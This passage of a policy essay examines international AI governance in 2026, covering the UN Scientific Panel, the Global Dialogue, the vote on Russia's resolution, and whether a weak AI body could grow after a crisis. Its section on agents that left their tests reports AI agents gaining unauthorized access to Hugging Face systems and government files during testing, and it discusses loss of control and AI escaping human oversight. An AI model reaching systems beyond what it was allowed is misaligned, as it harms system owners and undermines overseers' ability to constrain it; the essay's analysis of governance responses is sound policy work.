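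The Panel has a good deal of independence. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN employees can't serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. UN officials don't review or approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has similar independence.

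The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference. Governments, companies and civil society groups exchange views, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists what the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced there: a child safety pledge, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, and an initiative on environmental transparency. For the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, the co-chairs have the slightly harder task of consulting governments and trying to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

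The third body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Members compare methods and test models together. Any access a national institute has to a company's unreleased model comes from its own country's law or an agreement with the company, not from the network.

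| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Governance of non-military AI | Measuring and testing advanced AI |
| Powers | Assess research and publish reports | Hold discussions and publish a summary | Compare methods and run joint tests |
| Reach | Addresses all UN members, binds none | Open to all UN members, binds none | Covers only members, binds none |
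| Means | Existing UN staff and voluntary gifts | Existing UN staff and voluntary gifts | Each member's national budget |

The two UN bodies have no budget of their own. The resolution directs the secretary-general to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided they do so publicly. The Panel's support staff come from the UN's office for digital technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Both bodies are provisional in a way that the IAEA and the WHO never were. At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the two bodies. It may then decide whether to continue their terms of reference.

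The United States objected even to these mandates. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the American delegation complained about how the UN had chosen the Panel's members and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The Panel has no authority over AI. The concern makes more sense as a prediction that its mandate will grow, since several organizations with strong powers today began by giving advice.

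### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic separately reported that its own systems had reached outside computers during evaluations. All these incidents happened in testing, before the companies released the systems to customers.

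The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York. Its subject was the Hugging Face incident, which the Panel describes as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to losing control of AI. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that researchers had long named three conditions for this: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

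The Panel concluded only that stopping these agents didn't guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

The brief also shows how little the Panel can find out for itself. Its members relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, on an investigation by METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, and on published research. By contrast, the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq saw the hidden buildings themselves. If the two companies had disclosed less, the Panel could not have made them say more. The Panel observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every emerging pattern. That is a strong argument for an international duty to report incidents, but the Panel made no recommendations. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as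 options for governments to consider.

It is debatable whether the incidents amount to a crisis. Governments certainly noticed them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five such statements four years earlier, though some of those speakers were interested in jobs or access to technology. The known damage was also small, but this alone would not rule out a strong response. Iraq never completed its bomb, and the discovery of its weapons program still led to the Additional Protocol. In 1991, however, governments already had an agency with inspectors, and they broadly agreed that it should have been able to find what it had missed. In 2026 no such agency existed, and the governments that mattered most disagreed about whether the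 problem was international.

### Statements, forums and promises

The Security Council held a ministerial briefing on 23 September, its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make it a matter for the Council. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. He said that opposing these measures would serve some major powers that are trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

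In 2001 the United States led the UN Security Council in making law for every state. After the 2026 incidents it opposed new international authority, and it can veto any Council resolution. In November a Microsoft executive briefed the Council on how quickly attackers now exploit newly discovered security weaknesses. Such a briefing can put a subject on the Council's agenda but creates no obligations.

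Two days before the September briefing, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a call for control of the most advanced models. Twenty-two leaders signed it, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, but the leaders of the United States and China did not. The signatories asked developers to accept compulsory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution.

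Those two governments made a narrower arrangement with each other. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In an emergency this could be more useful than anything at the UN, because it connects the two states where most of the relevant companies operate. But it adds nothing to the mandate of any organization.

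On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may improve what companies do, but it consists of promises made in one country.

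#### Bridgetown

In late November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms, and to learn from one another's serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He also wanted independent oversight.

Accounts of Guterres's main request differ. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. dpa-AFX quoted a weaker request from the close of the summit, for members only to "begin discussions" on one. The two accounts are compatible if the year is a target for talks that have yet to start. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide how hard to press for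 the framework.

Gro Harlem Brundtland was also near the end of her term during SARS, but she could count on travellers to act on her advice. Guterres cannot rely on the public in the same way, because governments or companies have to carry out a framework for testing AI models.

French President Emmanuel Macron offered the most concrete idea about enforcement at Bridgetown, in a video message. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Governments already back up ICAO's audits in a similar way, by refusing flights. Macron's condition is only a proposal so far, and any government that applied it to American companies would have to expect the kind of retaliation threatened over the IMO's climate rules.

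### The vote in the Second Committee

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in 2025, according to its record of the meeting. Fifteen months later, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, split over a draft resolution to support them. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release of 25 November. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions.

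Russia introduced the draft resolution, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It affirms a central role for the UN in global discussion of AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. It also favours wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

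The opponents gave several different reasons:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun.
- The United Kingdom said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus.
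- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the opponents of using "tricks" to delay important decisions. The opponents' procedural complaint has some merit. Under the 2025 resolution, governments were already due to hold consultations around the second Dialogue and feed the results into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Adopting a resolution on the UN's role before those consultations could bias them. CNews, which relies heavily on Chumakov's account, reports that Western governments mainly resisted the passages on sharing technology. They may have objected for both reasons.

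The vote is a poor measure of how many states want stronger international oversight. Norway, Canada and Australia opposed the draft, although their leaders had signed the September call to explore an international institution. China supported the draft but had not signed the call. States were probably influenced more by who sponsored the draft and what it said about sharing technology than by whether they thought the UN should act on dangerous models. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

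Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. The money was missing because the Dialogue had been created without new funds. Every state may speak there, but the Dialogue will be less inclusive if some can't afford to send anyone.

Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that members would enlarge an AI mandate by vote. Of the states that voted for or against, 58 percent were in favour. A simple majority is enough in a UN committee, but the WHO and the IMO require two thirds to amend their constitutions. The draft gave the UN no new power over anyone, and a proposal that did might win even less support. The draft was due to go before the full Assembly in December.

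### Whether any mandate has grown

No international body had gained a new power over AI developers or governments by the end of November 2026. The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident was an early use of a right it had held since 2025. The Security Council heard about a new subject, but it already had the power to decide what threatens international peace. The global fund for AI would add to the UN's resources if donors paid into it, but Guterres was still describing it as a proposal in November.

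The clearest expansion was at the ITU, a UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications. The number of projects on AI agents in its security standards group rose from eight to 25 in a year. In July, with the backing of 54 governments, the ITU also started a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Much of this growth came before governments learned of the summer's incidents, so it looks more like the gradual widening that Barnett and Finnemore describe than a response to a crisis. The standards can specify how an agent proves its identity or what records it must leave, but not who has to follow them.

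National governments already use strong powers over AI companies. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide for 18 days, Biometric Update reported. No international body took part in the government's decision. California and the European Union also have binding rules for developers. These national and regional powers may reduce demand for an international mandate, at least among states that can regulate the companies themselves, while states without such leverage have more reason to want one.

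The incidents may still lead to changes, since the Additional Protocol took six years. But after Iraq, September 11 and SARS, members took a first formal step within months, such as ordering work on audits or setting a deadline for new regulations. UN members have taken no comparable step on AI. They have instead postponed a discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, but its first fixed opportunity to change what the Panel and the Dialogue may do is the review of the Global Digital Compact. That review will come more than a year after the Hugging Face incident. If punctuated equilibrium theory is right about how quickly attention fades, that is late to seek a change in their mandates, unless another incident happens first.

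## The argument for starting small and growing after a crisis

Some supporters of an international AI body accept that governments won't give it inspectors or binding powers yet. They would found it with a narrow mandate, such as collecting evidence and comparing test methods, and count on members to enlarge that mandate after a serious incident. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

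1. Governments cannot agree on a strong AI body now.
2. They can agree on a weak one, which will build up skill and trust.
3. A serious but survivable crisis will come, and investigators will be able to show what caused it.
4. The leading states will then want more authority in that body, rather than in a rival body or at home.
5. The new powers will arrive in time and fit the next danger.

The first premise is the reason for taking this route, and the other four must all hold for it to succeed. Suppose that each of those four has an 80 percent chance of holding if the ones before it do. The chance that all four hold is then

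$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows that a plan can be likely to fail even when each of its four steps is likely to succeed. Still, a 41 percent chance might be the best available if a strong body really is out of reach.

### Whether a strong body is out of reach

The American position hardly changed after the incidents of 2026. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

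China speaks more warmly of the UN, but it may not support inspections. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also see no reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate itself.

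Governments that want a strong body could go ahead without the United States and China. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose that a coalition of willing states found an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not delay the start for them. There is some demand for this. More than 30 countries now back the declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

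A coalition could set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, but it couldn't send inspectors into a laboratory in California. Its likely members also want different things. At the UN in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. The premise therefore holds for a body that includes both leading states, at least while Trump is in office, but nobody has yet tested it for a coalition.

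### Whether a weak body builds skill and trust

Siegele observes in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* that international bodies often start small. CERN, the European physics laboratory, began in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen, and the IAEA worked from a Vienna hotel until 1979.

But a small office doesn't always mean a small mandate. ICAO could adopt standards from the start, and the WHO's assembly could make binding regulations. Of the five organizations whose growth this argument relies on most, only the IMO began with purely advisory powers. One success is little evidence for a general rule, especially since researchers rarely study weak bodies that stayed weak.

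ICAO's history better supports choosing a narrow subject and granting real powers over it than starting small and growing after a crisis. At the Chicago conference of 1944, the United States wanted open competition in the air, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled this, and governments still trade landing rights in bilateral deals. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked that "everybody is against bad weather," and subcommittees did agree on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

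Regroup Playbook suggests dividing AI governance in the same way, with one global body setting shared safety rules and smaller groups handling disputes over export controls and computing power. This is sensible, but rivals will find AI safety harder to separate from their competition than weather reports were from air fares, because a thorough safety test can reveal what a model could do in a cyberattack.

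Whether a weak body builds skill depends on the work it does. ICAO's auditors practised on voluntary assessments before compulsory ones began. The UN's scientific panel, by contrast, reads and summarizes other people's research. National AI institutes are gaining relevant experience because developers let some of them test models, but even they have modest budgets. When the British government announced its institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

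A weak body has one advantage in building trust, because companies might report AI failures more readily to a body that can't fine them. In aviation, pilots and airlines report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Collecting reports of AI failures would give the body useful work from the start, if companies saw a benefit in reporting.

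A harsher objection is that a weak body lets governments claim to have dealt with the problem. ICAO's voluntary evaluations of airport security after Lockerbie may have reduced the pressure for something stronger. But it seems at least as likely that the alternative was no evaluations at all, since governments had shown little interest in compulsory ones.

### Chatham House's case for preparing for a crisis

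Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding global rules for AI may become possible only after a crisis. They do not want one, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They argue that a visible disaster can weaken vetoes and make inaction look worse than cooperation. Because the chance passes quickly, the outcome depends on what governments, companies and institutions have prepared.

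They name four conditions for turning a crisis into lasting rules:

- **Framing:** people must see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
- **Legitimate authority:** someone must be able to act quickly, and others must accept their right to do so.
- **Existing pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures must already be there to use.
- **Aligned incentives:** the main actors must gain enough from a reform to keep it going afterwards.

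The first case study is the financial crash of 2007–08, when more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers, and the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation. Lasting changes followed, including the Financial Stability Board and Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital. Poorer countries also suffered from the crash but had little say in the new rules.

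The second case is WannaCry, ransomware that locked files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit more than a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated much of the response because people trusted its expertise, and the government later centralized its planning for such attacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but it produced few new arrangements because no institution had jurisdiction.

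COVID-19 is a warning that governments may not cooperate even in a severe crisis. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China enforced strict quarantines. The WHO issued plans and warnings but could not make governments follow a common strategy.

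| Condition | Financial crash | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Shared threat with a well-understood mechanism | Attack on essential services | Disputed origin and mutual blame |
| Legitimate authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Trusted technical experts | Politicized experts and a weakened WHO |
| Existing pathways | Strong nationally and internationally | Strong in Britain, weak internationally | Emergency procedures without enforcement |
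| Aligned incentives | All major economies needed credit markets to recover | Companies and officials wanted to stop the spread | Governments put their own supplies first |

The comparison is useful, but the verdict on COVID-19 is too harsh. The paper finds that the pandemic produced little or no durable international architecture, although amended health regulations already bound most of the world when the paper was published in March 2026. The WHO also had one of the most developed emergency procedures of any international organization before the pandemic, so existing procedures evidently achieve little unless governments are willing to use them.

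The paper also changes its conditions when it draws lessons from the case studies, replacing "aligned incentives" with "symmetric harm", meaning damage that affects all the major powers alike. Symmetric harm would be easier to test, but it fits several earlier crises badly. The September 11 attacks struck one country, and SARS caused most of its damage in a few places, yet both led to new rules for nearly every state. After September 11, it probably mattered more that the injured country was the most powerful member.

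Wilkinson and colleagues are right that crises guarantee nothing, but their three case studies, chosen for variety, can't establish that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind." In Debre and Dijkstra's much larger sample, fewer than a quarter of organizations took on new tasks or instruments in the first months of COVID-19.

### Whether the right kind of crisis will come

To enlarge an AI body's mandate, a crisis would have to be severe enough to change minds, mild enough to leave governments working, and clear in its cause. The 2026 incidents had a fairly clear cause but did little known damage, and no international body gained new powers over developers or governments as a result.

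Finding the cause of a crisis may be the hardest part. In autumn 2026 American aviation authorities ordered the longest nationwide halt to take-offs since September 11, affecting as many as 1.5 million passengers. Some commentators blamed a new AI tool for planning traffic. The transportation secretary blamed work on an old copper telephone line, which had flooded the system with bad data. If people can disagree about the cause of that halt, they will disagree about a market crash or a power cut in which AI was one of several causes. Companies also hold most of the evidence, and those responsible have reason to withhold it.

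Some dangers may not produce a crisis until it is too late to prevent one. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues, according to Biometric Update, that releasing a sufficiently capable AI model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. A government that waits for an incident would miss the moment when prevention was easiest.

A supporter can fairly answer that the crisis need not be enormous, since the SARS epidemic and the discoveries in Iraq were each enough to enlarge a mandate. AI could also cause severe harm in one country or industry without endangering everyone. A serious but survivable AI accident therefore seems likely, but it is much less certain that governments will agree on what to conclude from it.

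If they do agree, they may conclude that the body was at fault. This is partly why the IMF lost its chance to gain authority over capital movements after the Asian crisis. An AI body that had declared a model safe shortly before a disaster could likewise be blamed and denied new authority.

### Where the leading states would put new authority

Governments have alternatives to a global body. They can regulate companies at home, as the United States did in June when it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. They can also make bilateral deals, such as the incident channel announced in September, although that month's Trump–Xi summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). After the two leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions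 that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These talks have limits too. The November meeting came days after the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

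The United States is also gathering allies. On 15 November it signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the United States would rather make its technology the world's default than negotiate common rules. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum in an article that Chesterman and Hall complain did not mention the UN.

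The United States and China, the two leading states, also have the most to lose from a strong AI body, because inspections of advanced AI would mainly affect their companies. The closer parallel is therefore the binding reactor rules that the United States opposed, not the wider nuclear inspections it supported after Iraq.

Still, if each government regulates only its own laboratories, neither can see what happens in the other's. An accident in one country could harm the other, and each would probably accept neutral inspectors more readily than its rival's, as Israel and Syria presumably did with ICAO's auditors. Some American companies have also asked for international rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has backed a "global standards body". But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent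 oversight of AI risks*.

The Center on International Cooperation thinks the coalitions and the US–China arrangement might eventually meet at the UN. That is possible, and there is a loose precedent in how governments strengthened the IMF alongside the new Financial Stability Board. The fourth of the five premises has the least evidence, because the leading states have so far strengthened the alternatives.

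### Whether new powers would arrive in time

After earlier crises, members took between 17 days and six years to adopt new powers or rules. The table measures each delay from the crisis.

| Crisis | New power or rule | Adopted after | In use or in force after |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | Security Council Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days |
| September 11, 2001 | ICAO security audits | 9 months | 14 months |
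| September 11, 2001 | IMO port security code | 15 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Financial crash, 2008 | IMF compulsory assessments | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations | 2 years 2 months | About 4 years |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | Intervention Convention | 2 years 8 months | 8 years 2 months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
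| Iraq, 1991 | IAEA Additional Protocol | 6 years | Over 8 years, and then in only eight states |

Members adopted only two of the eight within a year. By that standard, António Guterres's request at Bridgetown for an AI risk framework "within the next year" was ambitious (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The table is also too optimistic a guide, because it leaves out all the proposals that members refused.

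AI could change a great deal during such delays. Researchers often track its progress by task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. If that rate continued, task length would grow over a delay of $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/4}$$

The 14 months before ICAO's first security audit would cover 3.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 11. The six years before the Additional Protocol would cover 18 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 262,000. Over those six years, a model that could manage one-hour tasks at the time of the crisis would progress to tasks that take a person about 130 working years.

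The second figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. METR, which developed the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. Over 14 months, the faster rate implies growth by a factor of about 28, and the slower rate by a factor of four. Task length also doesn't measure danger, since a model can do long tasks harmlessly. The calculation supports only the conclusion that members would probably be writing rules for systems weaker than those in use when the rules took effect.

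Organizations can act before their formal powers grow, as the WHO did during SARS. This is the best answer to worries about delay, and it is a reason to found a body early. But the WHO had trained staff and some right to information, and the existing UN bodies on AI largely lack both.

#### Whether they would fit the next danger

International organizations tend to gain powers suited to the last crisis. The IMF's reforms after the Mexican and Asian crises did not enable it to foresee the crash of 2007–08. With AI, the first crisis might be a cyberattack and the next a failure in systems that control electricity, which would require different expertise.

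Broad powers stay useful for longer than narrow ones. The International Health Regulations of 2005 cover illness of any origin, so the WHO could use them for influenza, Ebola and COVID-19. A right to receive incident reports or examine models would be similarly flexible, though governments are likely to resist it because of that flexibility.

### Private developers and harms without a second attempt

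Chesterman and Hall describe AI governance as primarily a public-private problem, because governments everywhere are dealing with technology that companies control. The IMO and ICAO already reach private companies, which own most tankers and many airlines, through national authorities that know how to inspect a ship or an aircraft. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most regulators can't evaluate an advanced model independently or make a developer disclose how it works. An international AI body would therefore depend on national regulators that many countries have yet to build.

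The nuclear comparison has a further weakness. Inspectors can count uranium and seal a storage room, but people can easily copy software. Once a company loses control of a model's weights, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update notes. Governments could write better rules for later tankers after the Torrey Canyon spill. They could do the same for later models after the release of a dangerous one, but copies of that model would stay in circulation.

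The argument for starting small and growing after a crisis depends on the first disaster serving as a warning. That is a reasonable assumption for many AI risks, but not for the gravest ones, which are the main reason many people want an international body. If an AI system permanently escaped human control or helped someone start a catastrophic epidemic, people might be unable to learn from the disaster and write new rules, and in the worst case nobody would survive to do so.

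### Why Chesterman and Hall would not wait

Chesterman and Hall published their article on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They write that if governments wait for a crisis before building serious international institutions, "we will already have failed". They give four reasons for moving now: AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, national rules are diverging, companies resist outside scrutiny, and most countries have little influence over a technology that will reshape their economies.

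Chesterman and Hall's claim that prevention is almost always cheaper than repair is plausible for a catastrophe, though they offer no figures. The harder problem is that governments often know this and still don't act, as with airport security before September 11. Chesterman and Hall propose requiring agreement from fewer states, which seems more promising than persuading Washington first.

Chesterman and Hall disagree with the Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues less than their own title suggests. Both papers call for governments to build capacity before a disaster, and most of Chatham House's recommendations are about doing so. But Wilkinson and colleagues would mainly prepare tools for existing institutions to use, while Chesterman and Hall want a new agency to be operating by then.

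The proposed agency would also start small. It would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments regulate. It would not license every model, and the proposal does not include inspecting companies. If members later wanted the agency to carry out inspections, they would have to expand its mandate, and the United States and China would still have to let the inspectors in.

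## Writing the capacity to grow into an AI body's charter

An agency like the one Chesterman and Hall propose would need a procedure for adding powers later. If two thirds of its members had to ratify every change, it might keep its original tasks for decades. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new bodies, leaves the question of what rules should govern mandate updates to future research. The older organizations have several clauses that an AI charter could copy.

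### Changing the rules

The founders could put definitions, reporting forms and test methods in technical annexes and let members change them by tacit acceptance, as the IMO's members do. A definition of a dangerous model will quickly become outdated, and members could use this procedure to replace it in little more than a year. But a government can be bound by a change because its officials missed the deadline to object, and a majority could abuse the procedure by presenting a politically important duty as a technical detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a much more ambitious aim, guards against such abuse by requiring a formal amendment to change its purposes or governance, while allowing quick changes to technical categories and restrictions.

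The founders would also have to decide how many objections block an amendment. The IMO counts shipping tonnage as well as states, and the obvious equivalent in AI is computing power. But the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, according to research that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. If states with half the world's computing power could block an amendment, the United States could block any amendment alone. Counting only states would avoid this, but it risks producing rules that neither leading state accepts.

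Scheduled reviews let supporters of a larger mandate make their case without waiting for a disaster. The draft superintelligence treaty provides for review conferences every three years. It notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which is reviewed every five years, has relied on those reviews for non-binding measures because formal amendments are rare. Three years is a long time in AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold between reviews. Reviews also give opponents a regular chance to cut the mandate, and where decisions need consensus, one government can hold up the meeting over an unrelated dispute.

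Audits could be voluntary at first, as ICAO's were. The first ones might check whether a government's system for collecting incident reports works, which is much less sensitive than entering a laboratory. The auditors would gain experience and governments would learn what an audit involves, but the governments with the worst systems probably wouldn't volunteer. A government could also accept a few easy audits and then argue that compulsory ones were unnecessary. The charter could make that harder by setting a date for a vote on compulsory audits.

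### Learning about incidents and responding to them

After Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents. A similar duty for AI would let the body see patterns that no single company or country can, if incidents are defined well enough. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under California's law the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may never learn whether the theft caused such harm. They would require immediate international escalation, even if no one has been harmed, whenever a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its weights leak, or its developer loses control of it.

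Those who report may expose trade secrets or invite sanctions. Rival states could search the reports for weaknesses to exploit, and companies could bury a serious incident among trivial ones. In a proposal for a system within the United States, the Federation of American Scientists has suggested offering confidentiality to encourage reporting. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined a French appeal on 9 November and voluntarily promised to disclose known risks, but the announcement set no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

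After SARS, the WHO's members gave it the right to use unofficial information. The same right would matter most to an AI body when a government stays silent, because researchers, journalists and the victims of an incident could still alert it. Some reports would be wrong, and a competitor or an intelligence service could plant a false one. Like the WHO, an AI body would have to ask the affected state to verify a report before acting on it, with a short deadline so that the state couldn't use verification to delay.

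The executive head could also have a limited emergency power like that of the WHO's director-general, such as recommending that governments suspend a model. To keep a recommendation from outlasting the emergency, the charter could make it lapse after 90 days unless two thirds of the members confirm it. In a body of 60 members, keeping it in force would then take 40 votes, so 21 members could end it by withholding theirs. If it instead lasted until two thirds voted to repeal it, 21 members could keep it in force. With automatic expiry, a measure may lapse while the danger continues. An executive head could also get around the time limit by declaring a new emergency the next day, so the charter should rule out a second declaration on the same facts.

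A reserve fund modelled on the WHO's contingency fund would pay for the first weeks of an investigation. Members may resent money that sits unused for years, and an executive head eager to prove the body's worth might spend it on minor incidents. If the fund relied on donations, a large donor could refuse to refill it after an unwelcome finding. Funding it through compulsory dues would reduce that risk, though a member could still leave the body.

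### What the published designs propose

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early set of designs, describes four models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN's scientific panel now does much of the work proposed for the commission.

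Monitoring by the standards organization that Ho and colleagues proposed could range from self-reporting to checks on national regulators to inspections of large data centres. A growth clause could let the organization adopt these methods in steps. To persuade states to take part, they suggested offering access to AI technology or computing resources, or letting members restrict imports from countries without certification. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argued that deciding which functions AI governance needs matters more than choosing which existing institution to copy. This advice is useful for drafting a charter because members can add functions one at a time.

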